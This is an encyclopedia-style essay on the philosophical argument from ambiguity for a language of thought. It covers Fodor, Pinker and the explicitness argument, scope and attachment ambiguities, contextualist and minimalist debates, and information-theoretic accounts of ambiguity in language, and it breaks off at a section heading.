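# Ambiguity in Language and Thought: The Argument for a Separate Language of Thought

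## Sentences, thoughts and the argument that connects them

In the philosophy of mind and language, the argument from ambiguity is an argument that people think in an inner code rather than in English, Hindi or any other public language (a language that a community shares and uses to communicate). Philosophers call this inner code mentalese or the language of thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker have both defended the argument.

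The argument starts from the fact that one sentence can have two meanings. Pinker's *The Language Instinct* (1994) reprints seven ambiguous newspaper headlines, including "Drunk Gets Nine Months in Violin Case". A case can be a matter before a court or a box for an instrument, so the headline can mean either that a drunk is going to prison over a violin or that a drunk will spend nine months in a box. The writer presumably meant only the prison sentence. If the words have two meanings, what was in the writer's mind that had only one?

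Pinker argues that the writer of an ambiguous sentence knew which sense was the right one, so two different thoughts can go with one word, and therefore "thoughts can't be words". Dupre (2020) points out in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?* that arguments of this family all apply Leibniz's law, the principle that if two things are one thing, they have all their properties in common. Words are ambiguous and thoughts are not, so thoughts are not words. This argument depends a good deal on how one counts words, since a dictionary might well list two nouns spelled "case". Pehar, in *On Ambiguity and Two Arguments from Ambiguity*, objects that Pinker relies on an implausible view of ambiguity, and appeals instead to publicly observable features of how people use words to account for the different readings.

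### The argument in two premises

A more careful version comes from Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, in *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*. It has two premises:

1. Whatever we think in must be explicit.
2. Public languages are not explicit.

So we do not think in a public language.

A language is "explicit", in the technical sense used here, if the meanings of a sentence's parts and the rules for combining them are enough to determine the complete claim the sentence expresses, and if those meanings and rules stay the same from one occasion to the next. Arithmetic notation comes close, since "(2 + 3) × 4 = 20" makes the same claim no matter who writes it or where. The violin headline fails this test because readers need outside knowledge (what courts do, how big violin cases are) to settle what the writer meant. A sentence can also fail without being ambiguous. "It is raining"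 has no ambiguous word in it, but a hearer still has to work out where it is raining.

The argument is valid, because if everything of one kind has a property that nothing of another kind has, then nothing belongs to both kinds. The disagreement is therefore about the premises, including how strongly to take the second one. English contains ambiguous sentences, but it also contains longer ones that are less ambiguous, such as "A court sent a drunk to prison for nine months in a lawsuit about a violin". A critic could reply that someone who thinks in English might think in those. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that this reply might block the argument unless the words in the longer sentence are also open to several readings, and they believe those words are.

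The conclusion so far is purely negative, but Fodor and Pinker also claim that the inner code must have structure that public sentences lack. The headline alone does not establish this, because an inner code could separate the two readings of "case" by having one symbol for lawsuits and another for boxes, which would take a bigger vocabulary but no more structure. Dupre's sentence "She put the keys in the basket on the floor" is a better example. Either the keys start out in the basket and end up on the floor, or the basket is on the floor and the keys go into it. Each word has the same meaning in both readings, which differ only in how the words are grouped. An inner sentence with just one of these readings would need a grouping that the string of words does not show. *The language of thought as a logically perfect language* connects this requirement with Bertrand Russell's ideal of a language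 in which a sentence's structure never misleads anyone about its logical relations to other sentences.

After listing five problems with English, Pinker concludes that mentalese must be "richer in some ways and simpler in others" than any spoken language. He also considers that English speakers might think in a simplified and annotated quasi-English, and Apache speakers in a quasi-Apache, which fits poorly with the idea of a wholly separate code. He replies that these codes would have to resemble each other much more than either resembles its spoken counterpart, so they are probably the same. Ambiguity alone does not support this judgement of likelihood, because if annotations remove the ambiguity, a different annotated language in each person's head would work just as well.

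### Vehicles, contents and mental representations

The first premise is about vehicles, which are things that represent something. What a vehicle represents is its content. The printed sentence "Paris is north of London", the same sentence spoken aloud, and the German "Paris liegt nördlich von London" are three vehicles with the same content, which is false. Vehicles have properties that contents lack, since ink fades and speech takes time but their content does neither. A vehicle is ambiguous when it has two or more contents.

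A proposition is a complete content that can be true or false. "Paris" on its own has a content, the city, but it does not express a proposition because it is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats propositions as abstract entities that determine the conditions under which something is true, and adds that philosophers agree on little beyond that.

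A type is a repeatable expression, and a token is one occurrence of it. If the newspaper printed ten thousand copies, there were ten thousand tokens of a single headline type. Likewise, someone who thinks on Monday that the rent is due, and thinks so again on Friday, has two token thoughts of one type. The distinction matters for ambiguity because the type "case" has two meanings, while the writer used this particular token with one. The first premise therefore has to be a claim about types. An inner symbol must have the same content on every occasion, not just a single content on each. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique insist on this stability, which they think other readers of Fodor have missed.

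A mental representation is a state or structure in the mind that stands for something and that the mind uses in its workings. It need not resemble a word. In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way by means of cognitive maps, which represent the layout of their surroundings and are mental representations in the full sense. Fodor gave such representations a central place in his theory of belief. Writing *R* for a psychological relation peculiar to believing, the theory is:

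*X* believes that *p* ⟺ for some mental representation *S*, *X* stands in *R* to *S*, and *S* means that *p*.

The same analysis applies to wanting and fearing, with a different relation in place of *R*. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer pictures believing something as having a representation with that meaning in a "belief box."

The formula implies that if some *S* meant both *p* and *q*, anyone who stood in *R* to *S* would believe both. The headline writer could not believe the reading about a prison sentence without also believing the one about nine months in a box. Someone who thinks mental representations can be ambiguous would have to amend the theory, for instance by saying that something else in the mind selects one of the meanings on each occasion. Nothing rules that out in advance, so the first premise needs its own arguments.

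The theory does not cover everything people ordinarily call belief. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter without ever having considered the matter, and it would be odd to suppose that a representation of this was already in the box. Fodor restricted his claim to states that actually cause something in a person's thinking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry using the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program said of it that "it thinks it should get its queen out early", which was useful for beating the program, although nothing in the program had that meaning. The usual reply separates the representations a system handles, here those of board positions, from the rules by which it handles them, which may not be written down anywhere. The argument from ambiguity does not depend on how this dispute ends, since its cases are thoughts that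 somebody is having, such as the writer's thought while composing the headline.

### The language of thought hypothesis

A mental representation could be a map, a picture or a sentence. According to the language of thought hypothesis, the representations we think with are like sentences. William of Ockham developed a systematic version around 1323. The idea then received little attention for some centuries, until Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975) revived it by arguing that the best psychological theories of the time already assumed it.

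The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into two core claims. The first is that mental representation has a combinatorial syntax, meaning that some representations are simple and others are compounds whose parts are either simple or themselves compound. The second is that it has a compositional semantics, meaning that the content of a compound depends only on the contents of its parts and how they fit together.

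Formal logic has both features. Let *A* stand for "Gail is tall", *B* for "Alan is bald" and *C* for "Amanda is funny", and write "·" for "and" and "v" for "or". Then "(*A* · *B*) v *C*" is a compound, and so is its part "(*A* · *B*)". Whether the whole is true depends on whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true and on how they are arranged. The English string "Gail is tall and Alan is bald or Amanda is funny" could correspond to that formula or to "*A* · (*B* v *C*)". If Gail is short and Amanda is funny, the first formula is true and the second is false. The brackets show how the parts are grouped, which the English words, in that order and without punctuation, do not. The language of thought hypothesis implies that something in the head does the job of the brackets.

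Vicente and Martínez-Manrique distinguish compositionality from explicitness, which Fodor sometimes treated as equivalent. An explicit language must be compositional, but a compositional language can be inexplicit. English might be perfectly compositional, with the meaning of every sentence fixed by its parts and their arrangement, and still be inexplicit because some of those parts have two meanings or an incomplete one, which can make the whole sentence ambiguous or incomplete. Evidence that English is compositional therefore does not show that it is explicit enough to be a medium of thought.

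People can't expect to find mentalese by introspection. When they talk silently to themselves, they use the words of a language such as English or Hindi, and the hypothesis places mentalese underneath these words, in the brain's processing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares mentalese to the machine language of a computer.

Most of the case for the language of thought hypothesis does not depend on ambiguity. Fodor and others point out that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite stock of concepts, and that anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. A medium with recombinable parts would explain both facts, but English is such a medium. If these arguments succeed, they show that thought has a language-like vehicle, but leave open whether that vehicle is the thinker's own language, which Dupre calls the simplest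 proposal. Ambiguity is one of the standard reasons for rejecting that proposal, along with the facts that people learn natural languages, that these languages vary from place to place and that they are public. Some reference works define the language of thought as distinct from any natural language. Dupre's usage leaves the question open, which is more useful here because the other definition would settle what the argument from ambiguity is meant to prove.

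### Two senses of "thought"

The word "thought" can refer to a content or to a representation that has a content. According to Preston's *Introduction: Thought as Language*, the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the objective content of thinking, which many people can share and which could exist without anyone thinking it, from the subjective performance of thinking, a psychological episode that must belong to someone. He used "the thought" for the content. A cognitive scientist who describes thoughts as sentences in the head uses the word for representations, which are particular states of particular brains.

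Several arguments in this area slide from one sense of "thought" to the other. One example is the claim that the headline writer's thought was not ambiguous. If the thought is a content, the claim is trivially true, because to be ambiguous is to have two contents, and a content does not have a further content of its own. Nothing follows about the vehicle. The proposition that the newspaper conveyed was not ambiguous either, and nobody infers that the newspaper was not in English. If the thought is a representation, the claim is a substantial one about what went on in the writer's head, and the writer's knowing what he or she meant does not obviously establish it. Fodor's remark in a 2001 paper that a thought "just is its content" can cause the same confusion. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique think it badly put, because a thought is presumably the content of some mentalese sentence, which makes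 the remark at best uninformative and just as true of the proposition that an English sentence expresses. They suggest Fodor may mean that the vehicle of thought cannot be inexplicit about the content of its sentences.

The argument from translation makes a similar slide. Pinker asks how translation would be possible if thoughts depended on words. The question has some force against the view that a person's language determines which contents that person can grasp. It has much less force against the view that English speakers think in English and French speakers in French, because two people can share a content while their vehicles differ, as with the sentences about Paris and London.

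### Who holds what

The view that thinking takes place in public language has a long history. Plato has Socrates describe thinking as "a talk which the soul has with itself", and Vicente and Martínez-Manrique report that for almost two centuries the orthodox opinion was that each human being thinks in his or her own language. Among recent authors, they list Dennett, Derek Bickerton, Steven Mithen, José Luis Bermúdez and Elizabeth Spelke as holding some variant of this view, and Peter Carruthers as its most consistent defender. Dupre, however, counts Dennett, with Michael Dummett, among those who give language priority over thought without identifying the two. Noam Chomsky, at times, and Wolfram Hinzen, more firmly, have held that thought takes place in language, but by "language" they mean the grammar in an individual's mind rather than anything a community shares. Fodor and Pinker hold what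 Carruthers (2002), in *The cognitive functions of language*, calls the communicative conception, on which language only carries information into and out of a mind that thinks by other means. However, in a passage reproduced in *Fodor on Thinking in English/Pictures* (2011), Fodor admitted that he knew of no decisive arguments for the theory that all thought is in mentalese, and said that it would not surprise him if people did some of their arithmetic by running memorised procedures on public-language number symbols. In 2002 Carruthers still held that natural language combines information from separate systems of the mind, but by 2006 he had concluded that thinking ultimately takes place in some other medium, with language as a tool for it. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suspect that something like the argument from explicitness changed his mind.

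## How a sentence can leave open what is said

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique consider the second premise, that public languages are not explicit, the more controversial of the two. English sentences that leave something open are easy to find, but it is harder to say whether they all do so in the same way, and whether a speaker could, with enough effort, always replace them with sentences that leave nothing open. Anyone who believes that people think in English must hold at least that such replacement is possible.

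### Words, groupings and scope

In the simplest cases, a single word makes a sentence ambiguous. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a club for hitting balls, so "There is a bat in the box" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats these as two words with the same sound and spelling, though it adds that they could instead be treated as one word with two meanings. Words can also sound alike but be spelled differently, as "holey" and "holy" do, so "The temple is holey" is ambiguous when heard but not when read.

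A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. The word "dissertation" can mean an argument or a pile of paper, and one sentence can use both senses, as in "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking although yellowed with age". Linguists call this copredication, and Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, counts it among the topics that make polysemy important to philosophers. Copredication is awkward for the idea that an inner code simply has a separate symbol for each sense, because it is not obvious which symbol would go into this sentence. Many linguists doubt that there is a principled line between polysemy and ambiguity.

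Other sentences contain no ambiguous word and differ only in how the words group, like Dupre's sentence about the keys and the basket. These ambiguities multiply quickly. In "Ann saw the man with a telescope", the last phrase can attach to "saw" (Ann used a telescope) or to "the man" (he had one), which makes two readings. Now add a phrase: "Ann saw the man in the park with a telescope". "In the park" can attach to "saw" or "the man", and "with a telescope" can attach to "saw", "the man" or "the park", which would give six combinations. English grammar rules one of them out. If "in the park" goes with "saw", the phrase "the man" is already finished, and "with a telescope" cannot reach back over "in the park" to describe him. Five readings remain:

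1. The seeing took place in the park, and Ann used a telescope.
2. The seeing took place in the park, and the park has a telescope.
3. The man was in the park, and Ann used a telescope to see him.
4. The man was in the park and had a telescope.
5. The man was in the park, and the park has a telescope.

To get the general rule, count the places where the next phrase could attach. After "Ann saw the man" there are two, the verb and the noun. Each new phrase closes every place to the right of the one it attaches to and opens a new place, its own noun. So if "in the park" attaches to "saw", two places are open for the next phrase, and if it attaches to "the man", three are, which gives 2 + 3 = 5. The five readings in turn leave two, three, two, three and four places open, so a third phrase brings the total to 14, and a fourth brings it to 42. With *n* phrases the number of readings is

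(2*n* + 2)! / ((*n* + 1)! (*n* + 2)!)

These are the Catalan numbers. Ten phrases would allow 58,786 readings. Most are silly and no listener considers them, but the grammar permits them all. A code that distinguished readings only by adding words would need a new word for each.

"Every student read a book" has two readings for a different reason. Either "every" governs "a" or "a" governs "every", and whichever does the governing has the wider scope. In logical notation, with ∀*x* for "for every *x*", ∃*y* for "there is at least one *y*", → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the readings are:

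∀*x* (Student(*x*) → ∃*y* (Book(*y*) ∧ Read(*x*, *y*)))

∃*y* (Book(*y*) ∧ ∀*x* (Student(*x*) → Read(*x*, *y*)))

The first means that each student read some book or other, and the second means that there is one book they all read. If there are three students and they read *Emma*, *Dracula* and *Ulysses* respectively and nothing else, the first is true and the second is false.

Whenever the second formula is true, so is the first. The linguists Paul Pietroski and Norbert Hornstein, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, therefore ask whether such sentences are ambiguous at all. Perhaps the English sentence has only the first meaning, and a single shared book is just one of the ways it can be true. "Some man danced with every woman" is harder to treat this way. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* (2017) also gives it two readings, but its word order suggests the stronger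 one, on which a single man danced with all the women. Anyone who thinks the sentence has only one meaning, and that it can be true when every woman had a different partner, has to choose the weaker reading, which goes against the word order.

### What the context has to supply

"I am hungry" has one meaning, but it makes a different claim for each speaker. "I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the occasion of use, and by a simple rule it refers to whoever is speaking. The philosopher François Recanati has pointed out that "that" in "That dog looks dangerous" has no comparable rule, so a hearer has to work out from the available clues which dog the speaker means. The pronoun in "Everyone loves his mother" also leaves room for different readings, since the sentence can mean that each person loves his own mother or that everyone loves one particular man's mother. In "John loves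 his mother and Bill does too", the second half leaves out a verb phrase (linguists call this ellipsis), and even a hearer who knows that John loves his own mother may wonder whether Bill loves John's mother or Bill's. Some grammarians trace the difference to unpronounced structure in the sentence.

In four further kinds of case, speakers typically mean more than their words supply:

| What the words leave out | Sentence | Some things a speaker might mean |
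|---|---|---|
| Domain | All the students have gone on strike | All the students at this university; all those in this department |
| Place | It is raining | It is raining here; it is raining at the cricket ground |
| Relation | John's car is empty | The car John owns, drives or designed is empty |
| Completion of the predicate | John is ready | John is ready for his lecture; he is ready to become a father |

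When someone says "It is raining," the place is part of the claim, although no part of the sentence stands for it. The philosopher John Perry called the place an unarticulated constituent. He imagined a people, the Z-landers, whose thoughts about rain leave the place out too.

The four cases differ in how much the words alone provide. According to Recanati, the "'s" in "John's car" requires a relation between John and the car, and without one there is no claim to assess. "It is raining" does not require a place, since it can be used to claim only that rain is falling somewhere. Taken literally, the sentence about the students is also complete, but it means that every student there has gone on strike, which is false and which no speaker intends. In *Semantic Underdetermination and the Cognitive Uses of Language*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique therefore distinguish sentences that have no complete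 meaning until the context fills them in from sentences whose complete meaning is not what the speaker wants to convey.

Charles Travis's example of the leaves is more worrying, because nothing in the sentence looks like a gap. Suppose a set designer needs green leaves for a stage and a botanist needs green leaves to study chlorophyll. A friend offers them both the same dead leaves, painted green, and tells each of them, "Those leaves are green". It seems that the designer has heard something true and the botanist something false. Yet "those" referred to the same leaves both times, and no dictionary gives "green" a separate sense for paint. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique add "The kettle is black", where the kettle might be black with soot or made of black metal, and "Hugo is a sailor", where Hugo might go to sea for a living or only at weekends. If all these judgements are right, almost any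 ordinary descriptive word could leave something open.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

A sentence can leave something open without undermining the view that people think in English. "I am going to visit my aunt" leaves open whether the aunt is a mother's sister or a father's sister, but "aunt" has a single meaning that covers both, and the sentence makes a complete claim that a visit to either would make true. Linguists call such a word general. "Alan is bald" is vague, since some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique set vagueness aside on the ground that a thought about baldness can have one complete content even if that content is vague. I don't think anyone should object, since a person can surely think about an aunt without thinking about which side of the family she comes from. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, lists vagueness, unclarity, inexplicitness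 and indexicality as things people may confuse with ambiguity.

Linguists use several tests to tell ambiguity from generality. One is to check whether affirming and denying the same word or phrase produces a contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward, but it can be true of the side of a river, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot be true of anyone. The test also works on ambiguous structure. "The goose is ready to eat but it's not ready to eat" can be true if the goose is hungry and nobody has cooked it.

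Another test for ambiguity uses an expression once where both meanings would be needed. Colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a bad joke, an effect called zeugma. "Han and Chewbacca used superfluous hair removers" cannot mean that Han's remover was unnecessary while Chewbacca's took off unnecessary hair. Ellipsis works the same way. "I saw his duck and swallow under the table and I saw hers too" can be about both people's birds or both people's movements, but not one person's birds and the other's movements. By contrast, "Ann visited an aunt and Ben did too" is fine if one aunt was maternal and the other paternal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the ellipsis test to "I'm happy that every man met two women and Jim is too". The scope has to be the same in both halves, which is some evidence against the suggestion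 that scope ambiguities are only a matter of general and specific cases.

The tests have limits:

- If one meaning includes the other, a contradiction is hard to avoid. "Dog" can mean any animal of the species or only a male one, but "That dog isn't a dog" still sounds false.
- Small changes of wording matter. The sentence about Judy's dissertation sounds fine with "still" and "although", but "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" sounds odd.
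- Words such as "that" can fail the single-use test, although their variation comes from context and they have only one meaning.
- People hear different things. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that only a joker would put prime numbers, Wednesdays and navies into a single list of things that exist, and concluded that "exist" has several senses. Many later philosophers have not heard the joke.

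Saul Kripke proposed testing for ambiguity by checking other languages, since unrelated meanings should have unrelated words there. This works for "bat", but Croatian has *stric* for a father's brother and *ujak* for a mother's brother, and nobody concludes that the English word "uncle" is ambiguous. *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) sets out the limits of the contradiction test, then distinguishes tests of ambiguity from definitions of it and defends a definition. For controversial cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia recommends running many tests and treating the results with care.

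In Travis's example, "The grass and the painted leaves are green" doesn't sound like a joke, so "green" does not behave like "light" in the tests. A defender of English could therefore argue that "green" might be general in the way "aunt" is, and that "ready" and "John's" might be too.

### Minimal propositions

Minimalists such as Herman Cappelen, Ernie Lepore and Emma Borg take a position close to this. They hold that a well-formed sentence expresses a complete proposition without the help from context described above, though the proposition may contain little information. For Cappelen and Lepore, "John is ready" is true if and only if John is ready. Borg gives a more informative condition, that there is something John is ready for. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* applies the same idea to "It's raining", which it takes to express a proposition about a time but no particular place.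 On this account, hearers look for a place because the location of rain determines whether people get wet, carrots grow and roads become slippery.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique accept that people sometimes have very unspecific thoughts. Someone who overhears a stranger remark that John's car is fast may think only that a person called John stands in some relation to some fast car. But the two deny that such thoughts are typical. One reason they give is introspection, which a minimalist has no particular reason to trust. Their better reason is that thoughts are supposed to explain what people do, and a person who thought only that John was ready for something would not know whether to open the lecture hall or drive him to the maternity ward.

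This objection doesn't refute minimalism as an account of English sentences. A minimalist can agree that a speaker who says "It is raining" and reaches for an umbrella is thinking that it is raining here, but deny that the words mean that. This reply doesn't help someone who believes the speaker was thinking in those words, because the sentence would still explicitly express something other than the speaker's thought. Minimalist readings are also hard to believe in some cases. If "Those leaves are green" means that the leaves are green in some sense or other, then it is true of the painted leaves, and a botanist who replies "No, they aren't" is wrong.

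### Hidden variables

Jason Stanley and Zoltán Szabó hold that the missing material is part of the sentence's grammar. According to *Language in Context*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Stanley's essays, he thinks everything context contributes to the content of an utterance corresponds to something in the sentence's logical form, the level of grammatical structure that shows scope and similar relations. The contextualists who oppose him think context can also add material that logical form does not require.

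The main support for this view is the argument from binding. Applied to the students, it has four steps:

1. In "In every department all the students have gone on strike", which students the speaker means varies from department to department.
2. That can happen only if "every department" binds a variable, as ∀*x* binds *x* in the formulas for students and books.
3. So the sentence contains a variable for the relevant group, although nobody pronounces it.
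4. "All the students have gone on strike" contains the same variable with nothing to bind it, so context has to give it a value.

An analogous argument, based on the sentence "Wherever Ann goes, it rains", concludes that "It is raining" contains a variable for a place. The same kind of argument is used to conclude that "Peter is small" contains a variable for a comparison class.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique object that the method yields too many hidden variables. "There is a shade of green such that your eyes are green of that shade" is a grammatical, if ugly, sentence. By the same reasoning, "Your eyes are green" would contain a hidden variable for shades, but it seems to mean simply that the hearer's eyes are green. A defender could answer that the words "of that shade" introduce the variable and that the shorter sentence has none, but an opponent can then say the same about "in every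 department". Recanati replies to Stanley in broadly this way. He argues that the binding phrase also introduces the variable it binds, so it doesn't show that the sentence without it contains one. I find the fourth step the weakest for this reason.

Even if the general argument for hidden variables fails, particular words may have them. In *Weather predicates, binding, and radical contextualism*, Elbourne holds that "raining" has the unspoken content "the location occupied by *x*", where *x* can refer to someone in particular or be bound. For example, "Most climbers turn back when it starts raining" mentions no places, but the rain has to fall where each climber is. Elbourne thinks the proposal causes trouble for some radical forms of contextualism.

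Stanley's account could show that English is compositional and still leave it inexplicit. If "It is raining" contains a variable for a place, it resembles "She is tall", which nobody thinks determines by itself what a speaker is claiming. The hearer still has to work out which place or person is meant. For "I", knowing who is speaking is enough, but for a quantifier's hidden domain or the "'s" in "John's car", almost any fact about the situation might be relevant.

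### Pragmatic enrichment

Recanati, Robyn Carston, and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson hold that hearers often add content that nothing in the grammar calls for. Recanati calls this free enrichment. If someone asks "Are you hungry?" and the other person replies "I've had breakfast", the reply means that the speaker has had breakfast that morning, though the words by themselves would be true of anyone who had ever eaten breakfast. Martí's *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* presents the dispute with Stanley as being about whether context affects truth conditions in any way other than by giving values to variables, including silent ones.

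Theorists disagree over what to call the enriched claim. For Recanati, it is what the speaker said. Sperber and Wilson call it the "explicature". Kent Bach coined "impliciture" for content that goes beyond the words but is closer to them than a hint. A follower of the philosopher Paul Grice would say that the sentence keeps its literal meaning and that the enriched claim is only what the speaker meant. The choice of label matters less here than in the philosophy of language, because on all these views the words and grammar do not determine the proposition the speaker has in mind.

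Whether a sentence has a literal meaning at all matters more. Recanati thinks that many sentences have no complete literal meaning. If so, a person who had only the sentence "John's car is empty" in mind would not yet have a complete thought, not even a minimal one.

### Does paraphrase ever end?

Most sentences people utter are inexplicit, but English could still have explicit ones. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique distinguish two senses in which a language can be explicit. It is explicit in the strong sense if all its sentences are explicit. It is explicit in the weak sense if, for every determinate proposition a speaker might intend, it has a sentence that expresses that proposition by grammar and word meanings alone. English is not explicit in the strong sense, because some of its sentences are ambiguous, such as those about bats and telescopes. But the view that people think in English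 requires English to be explicit only in the weak sense.

A sentence that is ambiguous in the narrow sense has a list of readings, and a speaker can usually paraphrase the one they want. "There is one book that every student read" settles the scope, and "Ann used a telescope to see the man" settles the attachment. Missing places and domains are harder to spell out fully. The speaker can say "It is raining here", but what "here" refers to depends on the speaker, so a fully explicit version would need something like "It is raining in Oxford at noon on 3 May 2005". Even that leaves open whether Oxford is the city in England or the one in Mississippi.

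The open relations and predicates are more difficult. "John's car is empty" can become "The car owned by John is empty", and "empty" can become "has nobody inside", but if somebody is leaning in through the window, the hearer might ask whether that person counts as "inside". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique cite authors who find names no better. Carston thinks that a name refers to whichever of its bearers is prominent in the context, and the linguists Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff point out that in a waxworks "Ringo" can refer to the statue. Recanati adds that even "red pen" leaves something open and, following Friedrich Waismann, that so does every sentence with an empirical predicate. No one can paraphrase an empirical predicate with a non-empirical one.

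Vicente and Martínez-Manrique do not commit themselves on whether this process ever stops, but they think that if it does, it will be at a long and probably unmanageable sentence. In their paper on semantic underdetermination, they try out "I am Peter" as an example of a fully explicit sentence and then doubt it, because somebody might say it to show support for a Peter who has been condemned to death. They conclude there that the question is still open.

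I think the series of questions proves less than it appears to. A hearer can always ask something further, but the paraphrase may still capture the speaker's thought, because the thought may not contain an answer either. Someone who thinks that John's car is empty may never have considered people leaning in through the windows, and a paraphrase only has to be as definite as the thought. This reply works for questions that the thinker has left open, but not for Travis's leaves, because the botanist is not undecided about paint. A paraphrase of the botanist's thought has to exclude the painted leaves, and "naturally green" does so only if "naturally" doesn't raise the same difficulty. The case for endless paraphrase is also weak for mathematics, since "Seven is a prime number" has no empirical predicate, and Fodor himself was willing to allow that some arithmetical thinking uses public-language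 symbols.

Even if English has all the explicit sentences it needs to be the language of thought, people would still have to think in them. According to Vicente and Martínez-Manrique, people who introspect do not find sentences that specify who owns the car and what it is empty of. When people notice words going through their heads, they mostly notice two or three, which are even less explicit than ordinary speech. Carruthers once allowed that thoughts might be made of both words and mental images, as when someone thinks "I want this chair to go there" with an image in place of "there". Images could show what "this" and "there" refer to, but they would help much less with "John's car", because an image of John next to a car does not show whether he owns it or designed it.

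## Why speakers leave so much out, and how hearers fill it in

"John's car is empty" takes five syllables to say, and "The car that John owns has nobody inside it" takes twelve. Speakers almost always prefer the short version, and hearers almost always understand it. One explanation is that speaking is slow and guessing is quick, so speakers save time by leaving hearers a lot to guess. This helps the case for mentalese, which has to explain why people who think in an explicit code would talk in an inexplicit one. Pinker and the computer scientist Drew McDermott reply, as Vicente and Martínez-Manrique report, that a speaker has limited time and must hold an audience's attention, and so omits whatever the audience can easily gather from the situation. A thinker has no audience, so this reason for leaving things out doesn't apply to thought.

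### The price of a syllable

The linguist George Zipf gave an early version of this account in 1949. He thought that speakers and hearers want different languages. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, illustrate the speaker's ideal with a language whose only word is "ba", which would mean both "The accordion box is too small" and "It will rain next Wednesday". The hearer's ideal is a separate expression for every meaning. Zipf held that real languages are a compromise between the two. He predicted that a word's number of meanings should grow with the square root of its frequency, so a word used a hundred times as often as another should have about ten times as many meanings, and he reported a close fit. The weak point is the speaker's supposed ideal, because a speaker who could only say "ba" would constantly have to clear up misunderstandings.

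In 2000, Stephen Levinson made the same point more bluntly: "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". He concluded that a well-designed language relies as much as possible on the hearer's inferences, and that words serve more as clues to what the speaker means than as a full statement of it.

Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second on average, according to *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and so on. The researchers recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading aloud texts with roughly the same content. They counted the syllables per second and used large written collections to estimate how many bits a syllable carries in each language. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese syllable 8.0. Speakers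 of languages with less informative syllables tend to talk faster, which partly evens out the information rates. The evening out is far from complete, since information rates varied by 13.0% around their mean, compared with 17.3% for speech rates.

At the average speaking rate of 6.6 syllables per second, the longer sentence about John's car takes about one second more to say. That is not much for one sentence, but nearly every sentence would need to be lengthened in the same way.

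The figure of 39 bits has limits as support for Levinson. It measures how hard the next syllable is to predict, not how much the syllable means, although for these texts it correlated closely (0.91) with a separate estimate of meaning per syllable. Levinson's argument also needs the speaker to be the bottleneck, which the figure does not show. Speech might settle at this rate because speakers cannot comfortably go faster or because listeners cannot follow, and Coupé and colleagues suspect that both play a part.

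### What the context saves

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that any efficient communication system will be ambiguous so long as the context tells the hearer something about the meaning. They measure the hearer's uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to settle which meaning the speaker intends. If *M* is the set of possible meanings and P(*m*) is the probability of a particular meaning *m*, then:

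H(*M*) = −Σ P(*m*) log₂ P(*m*)

Suppose a speaker might want to mention any of four things: the bird called a crane, the machine called a crane, the animal called a mouse and the computer device called a mouse. If all four are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/4 and H(*M*) is 2 bits. A language that hearers could understand without context would need four different words.

Now suppose that the speaker is on a nature walk half the time and in the office of a building firm the other half, and that the hearer knows which. Only the bird and the animal are possible on the walk, and only the machine and the device are possible in the office. Two equally likely options remain in either place, so the average uncertainty once the hearer knows the context, H(*M*|*C*), is 1 bit. Two words are therefore enough, and English uses two, "crane" and "mouse". Someone who heard a recording of one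 of these words without knowing where the speaker was would find it ambiguous.

When the context is informative about the meaning, H(*M*|*C*) is less than H(*M*). This is true on average, though a particular context can leave a hearer less sure than before. An efficient language will supply only the H(*M*|*C*) bits that the context does not, and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that this is too few for someone without the context to identify the meaning without error. The proof holds whatever the meanings are, so it covers both word senses and grammatical groupings, but it requires speakers and hearers to use the context in much the same way. In the computer simulations of *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, languages that emerged when context was available had shorter and more ambiguous messages than languages that emerged without it, and communication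 succeeded more often.

A second argument is that ambiguity can save effort. Some words are easier than others because they are shorter, more common or closer to the language's usual sound patterns. Suppose a language has an easy word for one meaning and a hard word for another, and context nearly always separates the two meanings. Using the easy word for both saves effort whenever the speaker intends the second meaning and adds none when the speaker intends the first. The ambiguous language is easier overall if working out the intended meaning takes little enough effort.

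The first of these arguments is hard to use in favour of mentalese because it applies to communication of any kind. When a message passes between memory and reasoning, the receiving part of the mind may already have some of the information. An efficient inner code would then leave that information out, and its symbols would look ambiguous in isolation. Pinker's explanation of why language and thought differ therefore depends on the effort of articulation. A thinker does not have to move a tongue to have a thought, so there may be little to gain from making inner sentences shorter. However, speech rates don't show how much time or energy a brain needs to use an inner symbol.

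### Are easy words more ambiguous?

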